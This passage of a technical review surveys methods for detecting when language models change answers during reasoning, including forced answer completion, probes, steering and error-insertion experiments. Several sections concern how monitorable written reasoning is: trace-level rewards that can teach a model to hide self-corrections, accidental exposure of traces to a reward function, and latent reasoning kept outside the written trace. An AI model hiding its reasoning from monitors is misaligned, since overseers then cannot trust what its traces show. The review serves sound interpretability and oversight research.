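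The extractor's false alarm can also produce a false reversion. If the model had written "So the answer is 11:05" after line 3, the list would have contained 11:05, 11:15 and 11:05, although the model never gave up its first answer. A program could skip any sentence that starts with "suppose" or "if", but it would also skip "If that's right, the answer is 11:05". To study silent switches, it makes more sense to start with the extractor and have a judge remove the tried-out answers, because the cue search misses silent switches, so a judge would never see them.

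### Why contradiction detectors misfire

Software that finds contradictions can mistake a corrected answer for a self-contradiction. A common kind of detector estimates whether two sentences can both be true. Given "It arrives at 10:55" and "No, 85 minutes is 1 hour 25, so it arrives at 11:05", it should report a conflict. But the model has withdrawn the 10:55, so the text is a correction and not a self-contradiction. A reader can see from the word "No" that the matter is settled, but the word also makes the conflict between the two sentences more obvious.

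Comparing pairs also ignores the order of the answers. A text that changes from 10:55 to 11:05 contains the same conflicting pair as one that changes from 11:05 to 10:55. If a text gives one answer $m$ times and another $n$ times, it contains $m \times n$ conflicting pairs, whatever their order. A model that writes A, B, A, B, A and withdraws each answer before giving the next makes four answer changes and no self-contradiction, but a pairwise detector will report six conflicts.

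Deleting every withdrawn answer and comparing only the remaining text would work, but it is hard to decide what the model has withdrawn, and doing so requires reading the whole text. Even judges that read the whole text make many mistakes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, fewer than half of the contradictions that one judge flagged matched the human labels.

Lee and colleagues use a simpler signal, the number of phrases such as "which is impossible" and "can't be right". They describe it as a measure of unresolved inconsistencies, but a model that writes "that can't be right" has flagged a problem and may be about to fix it. The count also misses cases where a model gives two different arrival times without comment. Their own results support reading these phrases as signs of self-correction. After training with their method, correct traces contained an average of 0.92 contradictions that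 the model then resolved, compared with 0.47 after standard training, and they count this as an improvement in self-correction.

### Reconsideration in the visible answer

Sometimes a model changes its answer partway through a reply. A user might read, "The train arrives at 10:55. Wait, no, it arrives at 11:05." Many current models have a thinking mode, which produces a separate trace, and a faster non-thinking mode. None of the non-thinking interfaces that Wang and colleagues tested returned a separate trace, so a model that changed its answer in that mode did so in the reply.

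Wang and colleagues count an answer change in the visible text as leaked reasoning, a label that covers drafts, self-corrections and thinking markers but not a short, polished explanation. The label is broader than answer change, since "Wait, let me look at the image again" counts as a leak even if the answer stays the same. Leaked reasoning was one of four faults they looked for, and models showed at least one fault more often in non-thinking mode than in thinking mode, by up to 48.64 percentage points. That figure is weak evidence about everyday use, because they chose prompts that tend to provoke these faults.

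Their counting rule also leaves out some contradictions. If two incompatible claims appear within leaked reasoning, the judge records only a leak. The contradiction rate therefore can't be used to measure how often a model thought aloud and gave two answers without retracting either. The cue-plus-judge detector also misses these cases because it ignores cues outside the trace. An answer extractor can handle such replies if it treats the whole reply as a trace.

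Wang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with added penalties for the four faults. In non-thinking mode, the share of replies with any fault was 13 to 14 percentage points lower than with training for correctness alone, while overall accuracy changed by less than one point. Users get cleaner replies, but a researcher who counts visible answer changes before and after such training can't tell whether the model changes its answer less often or just writes about it less.

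### When the text doesn't show what drives the answer

The main limit of all these methods is that written reasoning may not show what drives the answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that a model may change course internally without writing it down, and that some of the shifts they detect may be superficial. The text may also show a change when the model's underlying answer stayed the same, as with the hypothetical model in the pencil example, which wrote 59 but would have answered 69 throughout.

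Training can make the text less informative about answer changes if the reward depends on how the reasoning looks. If a reward model gives tidy traces higher scores, attempts that contain "No, that's wrong" score slightly lower, and the language model learns to write such phrases less often. A text-based detector would then report fewer answer changes, even if the model's preferred answer changed as often as before. Rewarding visible self-checking would have the opposite effect.

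Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, reported errors in the company's training and other processes, found while developing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not believe the errors posed significant safety risks for a model at that level of capability. According to Redwood Research, one error accidentally exposed about 8% of the model's traces to the reward function and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood said an earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of the traces for Opus 4.6.

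Exposure alone doesn't show that the reward function penalized or encouraged changes of answer, and nobody seems to have measured whether it did. Redwood's author suspects that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but doesn't think accidental exposure is the main cause. He thinks training on traces mostly affects reasoning that a model can do without writing it down. If so, text-based detectors should be more reliable on hard problems, where the model needs the written steps, than on easy ones.

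An error as large as the 8% one is easy to find if someone looks for it. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contained a trace, the chance of seeing none would be $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. The same check would miss an error affecting 0.01% of inputs about 99% of the time. Redwood also suggests a more sensitive test, which is to alter only the trace in a response and see whether the reward changes. Developers can run this test automatically on many responses.

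Lee and colleagues use their pattern extractor during training to divide each trace at its stated answers. They then reward the segments that lead to a correct answer and penalize those that lead to a wrong one. This gives the model more precise feedback than a single score for the whole attempt, but it might also train the model to avoid stating an answer until its confidence is high. An extractor would then find fewer changes in the trace, even if the model still switched between answers before stating one.

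## Detecting answer changes by interrupting the reasoning or reading internal states

A model can switch from one answer to another without writing either down. Researchers look for such changes by prompting the model for answers partway through its reasoning, or by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read information about the answer from the model's internal activations. Either method works at any point in the reasoning, including long stretches where the text states no answer.

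### Forced answer completion

For forced answer completion, Datta and colleagues first let the model write a complete response, then elicit an answer after every sentence of its trace. Each time, they add the marker that closes the trace and an answer prefix (the beginning of an answer in the required format), then record what the model writes next.

They also elicit one answer with no reasoning. A trace of $n$ sentences therefore gives $n+1$ answers, which form the trajectory $T = (A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n)$. Each interruption uses a copy of the trace, so it doesn't disturb the original reasoning.

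The prefix makes it hard for the model to do anything but answer. For multiple-choice questions it is `{"answer": "`, so the next token should be the letter of an option, and the experimenters record the most probable letter. For questions with a numerical answer the prefix is `\boxed{`, and they record the most probable next token.

These choices affect what counts as a change. If only the top option matters, a fall in its probability from 51% to 49% can count as a switch, just as a fall from 99% to 1% does. The correct answers to the numerical questions were all one token long, but a wrong answer could be longer, and only its first token would count. With a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits, 59 and 51 would both be recorded as 5.

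Datta and colleagues also studied search queries, which rarely match word for word. They treated two queries as the same answer if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the queries) had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. A query that changes slightly after every sentence could therefore end up very different from the original without any of the changes counting as a switch.

### Counting switches and flips

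Suppose that a question has the options A to D and that forced answer completion gives the trajectory C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D. The first answer has index 0, so the trace has seven sentences. The number of answer switches is

$$\text{Switches}(T) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} [A_i \neq A_{i+1}]$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. This trajectory has 3 switches: C to B, B to C, and C to D.

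The final switch index is the last step before the answer changes for good:

$$t^* = \max \{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

Here $t^* = 4$, because the answer is C at step 4 and D from step 5 onwards. If the answer never changes, $t^*$ is −1 by convention.

A transient answer flip is a departure from an answer that ends within $k$ steps. Datta and colleagues use $k = 3$ by default:

$$\text{Flips}(T) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-k-1} \big[\, A_{i+\ell+1} = A_i \text{ and } A_{i+1},\dots,A_{i+\ell} \neq A_i, \text{ for some } 1 \le \ell \le k \,\big]$$

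The example contains one flip, in which the answer goes from C at step 1 to B at step 2 and back to C at step 3. The later move to D isn't a flip, because the model doesn't return to C afterwards.

The formula's sum stops at $n-k-1$, so with $k = 3$ it leaves out wavering at the very end of a trajectory, such as an ending of C, B, C. The formula also counts brief departures from every answer, including an answer that itself interrupted another. A trajectory that starts C, B, C, B, C and then stays on C has three flips, because the model briefly leaves C twice and B once, in the stretch B, C, B.

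To remove brief departures, Datta and colleagues use hold-for-$k$ smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared $k$ times in a row:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i = A_{i-1} = \dots = A_{i-k+1} \\ \tilde{A}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, and with the first answer accepted as it stands, the example becomes:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
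|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D |
| After hold-for-2 | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

One switch remains, from C to D, and the rule registers it at step 6, one step late. In general the delay is $k-1$ steps. The rule never looks ahead, so it can run while the model is still reasoning, but it misses any change in the last $k-1$ steps. If a trajectory ended C, C, C, D, the smoothed version would end on C even though the model's final answer was D.

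Datta and colleagues don't state which $k$ they used for their smoothed results. Smoothing removed most of the switches they had found on multiple-choice questions, and without $k$ a reader can't tell how brief the removed switches were.

### Counting returns

None of these measures identifies a reversion that lasts. In the trajectory C, C, C, D, D, D, D, D, C, C, C, the model leaves C for five steps and then returns to it. The flip count is 0 because five steps is longer than the window of three. The switch count is 2, but it would also be 2 if the model had ended on B instead of returning to C. A wider window would catch this case but would still miss departures longer than the window.

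A return count solves the problem by checking whether each new answer has appeared before:

$$\text{Returns}(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \big[\, A_{i+1} \neq A_i \text{ and } A_{i+1} = A_j \text{ for some } j < i \,\big]$$

Every switch leads either to a new answer or back to an earlier one, so the number of returns equals the number of switches minus the number of different answers, plus 1. The first trajectory below has 3 switches and 3 different answers, so it has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 return.

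| Trajectory | Switches | Final switch index | Flips ($k=3$) | Switches after hold-for-2 | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, C, C, D, D, D, D, D, C, C, C | 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C, C, C, D, D, D, D, D, B, B, B | 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only the last column separates the second trajectory from the third. But the return count treats a one-step flip and a five-step departure alike, so it is best to report how long each departure lasted, here 1 step and 5 steps. Another option is to count returns after smoothing, which gives 0 for the first trajectory and 1 for the second.

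A high return count does not by itself show that the model had a reason to go back. With four options, any trajectory with more than three switches must include a return, so a model that picked an option at random after every sentence would often return to earlier answers.

### Probes for the coming answer

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe that takes the hidden state $h$ of the last token in a sentence and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

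$$m = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight from $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the score is high when the current elicited answer matches the final one.

The probe's training labels come from forced answer completion. Each training example requires a finished trace, because the experimenters can't tell at an intermediate step whether the current answer will be the last. They then elicit the answers, find the final switch, and label the steps. Once trained, the probe can score an unfinished trace without interrupting it.

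The labels don't quite fit the description of the probe. According to the paper's appendix, a step gets a positive label if it comes after the final switch and a negative label otherwise. For C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, this is the same as labeling steps by whether they match the eventual answer, since only the last three steps match D. But in the trajectory that goes from C to D and back, the first three answers match the eventual C and still get negative labels. The probe therefore learns whether the answer has stopped changing, which differs from whether it matches the eventual answer exactly when the trace contains a lasting reversion. Labeling each step by whether its answer matches the eventual one would be better for finding reversions. An accurate probe would then give a high score, a low score and a high score again as the model left an answer and returned to it.

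Datta and colleagues tested their probe as a rule for stopping early. On multiple-choice questions, it saved Qwen3-4B 483 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while stopping at random saved 513 tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The difference in accuracy was much larger on numerical questions, where the probe saved 836 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 952 tokens and 21.8 points for random stopping. The hidden states evidently contain information about whether the answer has settled. However, answers are more likely to have settled late in a trace, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising how far the model has got, and the experiment didn't include a rule based on position alone.

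Another kind of probe predicts which answer the model will give. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on a single token's hidden state barely beat chance at this. An attention probe, which learns which tokens matter most and combines their hidden states, did better. It gives a probability for every option at every point in the trace, so an answer change appears as one option overtaking another. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first reached 90% for the option that would be right in Python 2. When the trace turned to the differences between the two versions, the text and the probe both moved to another option.

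Written signs of a change did not always coincide with a shift in the probe. Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark every step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others, so they were more common in traces where the model was less certain. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as at other times. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the written signs tended to come before the shift. The results also changed substantially with the size of the window of steps examined, so a word such as "wait" does not reliably show when an internal change happened.

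Other probes predict whether the final answer will be correct. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a linear probe reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace, meaning it scored a correct trace higher than an incorrect one about 94% of the time. Such a probe is less useful for detecting answer changes, because a model that switches from one wrong answer to another still ends up with a wrong answer.

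### What a probe cannot show about causes

A probe that predicts the answer shows that the hidden state contains information about it, but the model may not use that information, or may use it for something else. Experimenters can test this by steering, which means adding the probe's direction $w$ to the hidden states while the model is writing and checking whether its behaviour changes.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that a model's response to an error was much easier to predict from its internal states than to change by steering them. They planted an error in a correct trace by the small open model Gemma-2-9B and made the model continue from there. It either ignored the error, corrected it openly or followed it to a wrong answer. Probes predicted which of these would happen well above the baseline. Yet steering along a single probe direction, over 11,556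 generations, failed to turn one behaviour into another. Combining eight directions at the strongest setting changed the behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. These results rule out the simple reading that a single probe direction controls the behaviour. The model may still use the information the probes detected, since adding a fixed direction is a crude intervention.

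In the same experiment, switching from keyword-rule labels to labels from a language model lowered the probe's accuracy from 99.9% to 75.0% on the same hidden states. The keyword labels had partly reflected which kind of error the experimenters had planted, and the probe could detect that difference. A probe that predicts the coming answer also depends on its labels, which come from forced answer completion, so any flaw in the elicited answers carries over to the probe.

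Even when steering changes an answer, the reason can be unclear. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering along a direction available before the reasoning began could flip the final answer. The steering might have changed an answer the model had already settled on, or it might only have made certain tokens more likely when the model wrote its answer. The paper proposes testing this by switching the steering off before the final-answer phrase, but leaves the experiment to future work.

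Activation patching is a more direct test that copies a hidden state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an earlier finding that hidden states from a trace that ended on a wrong answer could still produce the correct one in another run. Patching shows that such a state can lead a model to the correct answer, whereas a probe alone could only suggest that the answer was present in the state. Patching does not explain why the original run ended differently, a question researchers try to answer with attribution graphs, which map how internal features influence one another.

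### Elicited answers can copy the text

A weakness of forced answer completion is that the model may simply repeat the last answer in the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested this with school mathematics problems. When the prompt contained correct reasoning steps but ended with a wrong answer, in the form "The answer is X", Qwen 2.5-3B gave that wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials and the correct one in 28%. It was right 97% of the time when the closing line was correct, and 6% of the time when the prompt contained no reasoning.

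The model could use the steps, since in a separate test it answered 58% of problems correctly when they had no closing answer. When a wrong closing line was added, it followed the wrong answer 87% of the time. It still did so 69% of the time when reading its own traces, so the problem wasn't that someone else had written the reasoning.

Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came last, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question. On the same problems, the rate with the wrong answer last fell to 6% for the 14B version and 1% for the 32B version. Training a model to reason didn't prevent the problem. Qwen3-8B, which Datta and colleagues tested, followed the wrong closing line 73% of the time, and a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did so 98% of the time.

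An elicited answer is most likely to mislead just after the model has stated an answer. In the pencil example, line 4 reads "Then 74 − 15 = 59, so the answer is 59." If the model is interrupted here and answers 59, it may have worked from the 74, or it may have copied the end of the line. The elicited answer is still an accurate record of what the model would say if stopped there, but it isn't independent evidence that anything other than the text has changed.

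A small edit would help to tell these possibilities apart. An experimenter could change only the last number in line 4, so that it reads "Then 74 − 15 = 59, so the answer is 58", and elicit the answer again:

- A model that copies the last answer gives 58.
- A model that relies on the calculation gives 59.
- A model that has stayed with its original answer gives 69.

Garcia's prompts were a harsh test because they all ended on the wrong answer, whereas most sentences in a reasoning trace don't state an answer. The 63% copying rate therefore may not apply to elicited answers in general. As a precaution, researchers can reasonably report switches that occur right after a stated answer separately from other switches.

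A related problem affects the start of the trajectory, where the model may have nothing to copy and nothing worked out. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B during its own reasoning on 200 problems and asked for an answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Most of the early answers were presumably guesses, because forced answer completion doesn't let the model say it doesn't know yet. When a calculated answer replaces a guess, the trajectory records a switch, but it would be misleading to say the model went back on anything.

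Interrupting the reasoning can also distort the answer. Boppana and colleagues found that in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, probes improved as the trace went on, but forced answers did not. They suggest that the forced prompt may be too unlike the text these models produce on their own. If so, forced answer completion can miss an answer already present in the hidden states.

Comparing forced answers with ordinary ones doesn't show how large this distortion is. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), on 67% of test questions, the immediate answer of a model trained to forecast events matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. On the rest, the reasoning may have changed the model's answer, or forcing the model to skip the reasoning may have changed it.

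### When a stable answer has not settled

It seems natural to treat an elicited answer as settled once the model is confident in it, or once it has given the same answer several times in a row. Developers use both signals to cut reasoning short and save computing time. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, checked how often these signals go wrong. They took complete traces from five reasoning models on five benchmarks, elicited an answer at every step, and looked at the first point at which each rule would have stopped the model:

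| Stopping rule | Answer wrong at the first stop | Share of those wrong answers that the model later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.95 | 44% | 42% |
| Three identical answers in a row | 64% | 55% |

Multiplying across the rows suggests that about a fifth of the stops under the confidence rule, and about a third under the repetition rule, would have cut the model off before it corrected a wrong answer.

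The second rule is the same condition that hold-for-3 smoothing uses to accept a new answer, so a switch that survives smoothing may not be a decision. The model may give the same wrong answer at several consecutive steps because it hasn't reached the part of the problem that would change it. Min and colleagues used steps that were usually longer than a sentence, so getting the same answer at three consecutive sentences would probably be even weaker evidence.

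Stricter settings didn't solve the problem when Min and colleagues tested confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and runs of one to eight identical answers on one model and two difficult benchmarks. No setting was both safe and efficient. Their own method waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself before checking the answer. It saved 26.2% of tokens on average while preserving accuracy, which suggests that it helps to check whether the model is still doing new work as well as what it would answer.

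The final switch index avoids these false alarms because it uses the whole trace, but it can only be computed after the trace ends. Min and colleagues count a model as having reached its final answer at the first step where the elicited answer matches it. For the trajectory that goes from C to D and back to C, that is step 0, although the model would have answered D at five of the later steps. The final switch index instead dates the final answer to step 8. Min and colleagues estimate that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the model has reached its final answer, but this estimate will be too high if many traces leave the final answer and later return to it.

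### Reasoning that is never written

Some models do part of their reasoning without producing any text. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its hidden state back into itself for several internal steps before it starts to write. Searching the text cannot reveal an answer change during those steps, and they leave no written trace to cut.

Answers can still change during these steps. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, read out the candidate answers of small latent-reasoning models after each internal step. Once an answer had formed, later steps sometimes corrected a wrong answer and sometimes made a correct one wrong, with little net gain. Adding a rule for stopping earlier raised accuracy in every setting they tried, in the best case from 71.7% to 78.9%.

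Making a latent reasoner write something in order to read its state can interfere with its reasoning. Chen and colleagues turned the hidden state into a single written token partway through, added the token to the input and let the model continue. Its progress towards the correct answer slowed markedly, while a random disturbance of similar size did much less harm. Anyone eliciting answers from a latent reasoner should therefore use a copy, as with an ordinary trace.

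Probes can follow the internal steps more closely. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) describes an image generator that refines a hidden state several times before each change to the picture. A probe translated every version of that state into a candidate solution, and the researchers counted how many rules each candidate broke. In up to a fifth of samples, early in the process, the candidates became worse than the starting point before recovering. This looks much like the detours in written reasoning, although a worse candidate isn't necessarily a different answer in the sense used for question answering.

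Researchers can also test whether an internal state affects the answer. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) used pairs of puzzles that were identical except for two swapped connections, one of them on the path to the solution. It copied the hidden state at a given step from one puzzle into the other and counted how often the model then gave the answer to the puzzle the state came from. When the model does this, the copied state must have carried something that the answer depends on, which a probe can't establish.

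These experiments used small or specialised models, but the issue may now extend beyond them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model makes limited use of "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model reason outside its written trace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worried that developers could scale up the technique until a model's reasoning was almost entirely hidden. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning is a core goal of the company's research.

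With limited recurrence, forced answer completion should still work between written tokens. It would miss a change from C to D and back to C that happened before the model wrote its next token. A probe on the internal iterations might catch that change, but training one requires access to the model's hidden states, which outside researchers generally don't have for commercial models such as Astra.

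## The view that changes of answer repair mistakes

According to the repair explanation, a model drops an answer because it detected an error in the reasoning behind it. If so, a model should flag errors that someone inserts into its reasoning and also find errors it made itself. It could do both and still gain no accuracy overall if it also dropped enough correct answers.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint by Guo and colleagues that appeared in January 2025. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was looking for the sum of the real solutions of this equation, where $a > 1$:

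$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

The model squared both sides twice and reached an equation in $x^4$. After some lines that the paper leaves out, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and began to square both sides again.

The example is weaker evidence of repair than its fame suggests. The printed part contains no mistake and no answer, so it can't show a model dropping an answer because of an error. The steps before "Wait" are correct, and the steps after it start to repeat them. The model did have something to check, though, because squaring an equation can add false solutions.

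The training of R1-Zero gives a better argument, because it rewarded correct answers and reconsidering became common, which would be hard to explain if reconsidering never helped. But training can also reinforce a habit that accompanies correct answers without causing them. Inserting errors on purpose is a more direct test, because the experimenter knows where the error is.

### Recovery from inserted errors

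Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct traces from nine open reasoning models, altered each trace at one point, and let the same model continue. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had already solved. The alterations came 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and were of seven kinds:

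- **Harmless:** a correct step written by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
- **Noise:** random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- **Misleading:** a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

They sampled eight continuations each time and counted a recovery if at least five reached the correct answer. Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases. It was weakest in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and when the alteration came early. Two of the larger models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning.

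The text often looked like repair too. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the trace than on the model that had started it. When QwQ-32B continued altered traces from the 1.5B model, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. When the 1.5B model continued altered traces from QwQ-32B, it recovered on 67.1%, about the same as on its own traces.

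One of the paper's examples of a wrong step is correct. In the problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number $N$ gives a number that is 12 less than nine times $N$, and the "wrong" step is that $500 + N$ is 12 less than $9N$. Another language model wrote the wrong steps, and if it often wrote correct ones instead, the recovery rate for wrong steps is too high. However, the paper's example of a false fact is false, and models recovered about as well from false facts.

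### Recovery from a finished wrong solution

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much worse recovery. They tested five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and coding questions. Each model had to continue a trace that began with one of four kinds of inserted text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question.

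All four kinds of text reduced accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Rambling reduced it the least. With short unrelated openings, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

The two experiments probably disagree because the models had to recover from different things. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step, after the model had written at least a tenth of a correct trace. Yang and colleagues gave the model no reasoning of its own to return to, and their wrong solutions were complete, often with a final answer at the end. Garcia's finding that models copy the last answer in the text suggests that such solutions are much harder to recover from. Yang and colleagues also used harder questions, since they took the wrong solutions from a 1.5B model and included only questions that it had failed at least once in five attempts.

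The second experiment is more relevant to answer changes, because a model has to abandon an answer to recover from a finished wrong solution, but not to fix a bad step before it has reached an answer.

A model can identify bad reasoning and still fail to recover from it. When Yang and colleagues asked the larger models directly whether a piece of reasoning addressed the question, the models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, but the same text still misled them when it was in their own trace. The models were poor at recognising wrong solutions, however, and did worse at this than at solving the questions from scratch.

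### What phrases of doubt contribute

Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" seem to help models recover. Von Recum and colleagues found that 15.3% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that went on to reach the correct answer.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten text expressed much less doubt (in 6.8% of sentences), and so did the text the model wrote next (7.6%). Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it kept the content the same. This fits the idea that doubt helps a model find mistakes, but it isn't conclusive, because the paraphrases changed the whole style of the trace and most models then reasoned for much less time.

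A model can express doubt even when there is no error, as when one wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" after a correct step from another model and carried on. Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" after each alteration to the logic problems. This raised recovery by 20.5 percentage points when unrelated reasoning appeared early in the trace, but by about one point or less after a wrong step or a false fact. Models already recovered from most of those, so there was little room for improvement.

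A model can also recheck the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues read 30 traces in which the 70B model had failed to recover from a short unrelated opening. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once, but it only checked its work on the unrelated question and never identified it as the wrong question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution, or after a full solution to an altered question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

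### A wrong trace followed by a right answer

Sometimes a model repairs a mistake only after the trace has ended. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5 write the opening of a trace, ending with an arithmetic error, and then had another model continue it. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6, and the model continued from it to an answer of $20. After the trace ended, the model wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, $18.

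This is a revision under the decision procedure above, because the reply contains a new calculation. It is also a self-contradiction, because the model never withdraws the $20.

The pattern was common in three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they corrected fewer than 6% of the errors within the trace but often gave the right answer afterwards. Qwen3-4B corrected 42.7% within the trace. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems on which a wrong trace led to a right final answer, first in the basic experiment and then in three controls:

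| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error inserted | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Same, with the question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Same, with the answer starting "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Error inserted, newly written problems | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |

The new problems show that the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. The other two controls test whether the models ignored their traces and solved the questions again. Phan and colleagues conclude that they didn't, because the pattern persisted both when the models had only the trace and when the prompt pushed them to rely on it.

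That conclusion is too strong, because the control rules out solving the problem again from the question but not from the trace. In the duck example, the trace contains the numbers 16, 3, 4 and $2, so a model that can't see the question can still redo the calculation and get it right without detecting that the first attempt was wrong.

Phan and colleagues then looked for a sign of error detection in the hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. A linear probe separated recoveries from ordinary correct runs almost perfectly. The probe might have detected only that the trace contained an error, so they also applied it to runs with an inserted error and a wrong final answer. It labelled 64–68% of these as recoveries. They consider this close to the 50% expected by chance, but a probe that detected only recovery should have labelled very few of these runs as recoveries, so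 this one apparently responded in part to the error in the trace.

A second probe, trained to tell successful recoveries from failures, avoided this problem and reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. But if it also used states from the final answer, it may have scored well by detecting whether the model was writing a correct solution. Reading the states just before the answer began would better test whether the model had already detected the error.

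The steering experiment is more persuasive. Phan and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state in ordinary runs from the average in recoveries, and called the difference the critique vector. The tokens most closely associated with it included "Nope", "wrongly" and "Wait". Adding the vector while Qwen3-4B worked on problems with inserted errors raised accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also made models better at finding the wrong step in other people's solutions, usually by a few points. Jia and Mu had much less success with steering, but they were trying to turn one kind of response to an error into another, which may be harder than making recovery more frequent.

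### How often models retract their own answers

Inserted errors show that models can repair mistakes. They don't show how often models do so with mistakes of their own. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied this in three models that don't write a reasoning trace. Their test worked as follows:

1. The model answered a question that often leads to errors, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". One wrong answer was Hillary Clinton.
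2. The experimenters asked the model separately where that person was born and what their profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies showed that it knew the facts that ruled the answer out.
3. They put the answer back after the original question and let the model continue.
4. Another language model judged whether the continuation retracted the answer.

The Wikidata questions set two conditions, as in the example, and the celebrity questions asked for the child of a given parent. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model retracted:

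| Model | Wikidata questions | Celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

When the models retracted an answer, that answer was wrong 77–99% of the time. But they rarely retracted, even though they could and had the knowledge they needed.

A model may fail to retract a wrong answer partly because it stops writing too soon. Llama ended its text right after the answer in 74% of the Wikidata cases. When Yang and Jia added the word "is", so that the model had to continue the sentence, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. The same change made no real difference on the celebrity questions.

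Yang and Jia also trained probes on unrelated quiz questions to tell true answers from false ones, and used the probes' score as a measure of the model's "belief" in its answer. On the new questions, the score was a poor predictor of whether an answer was correct but a much better predictor of whether the model would retract it. The models retracted more than 70% of all answers when steered towards disbelief, and almost none when steered towards belief.

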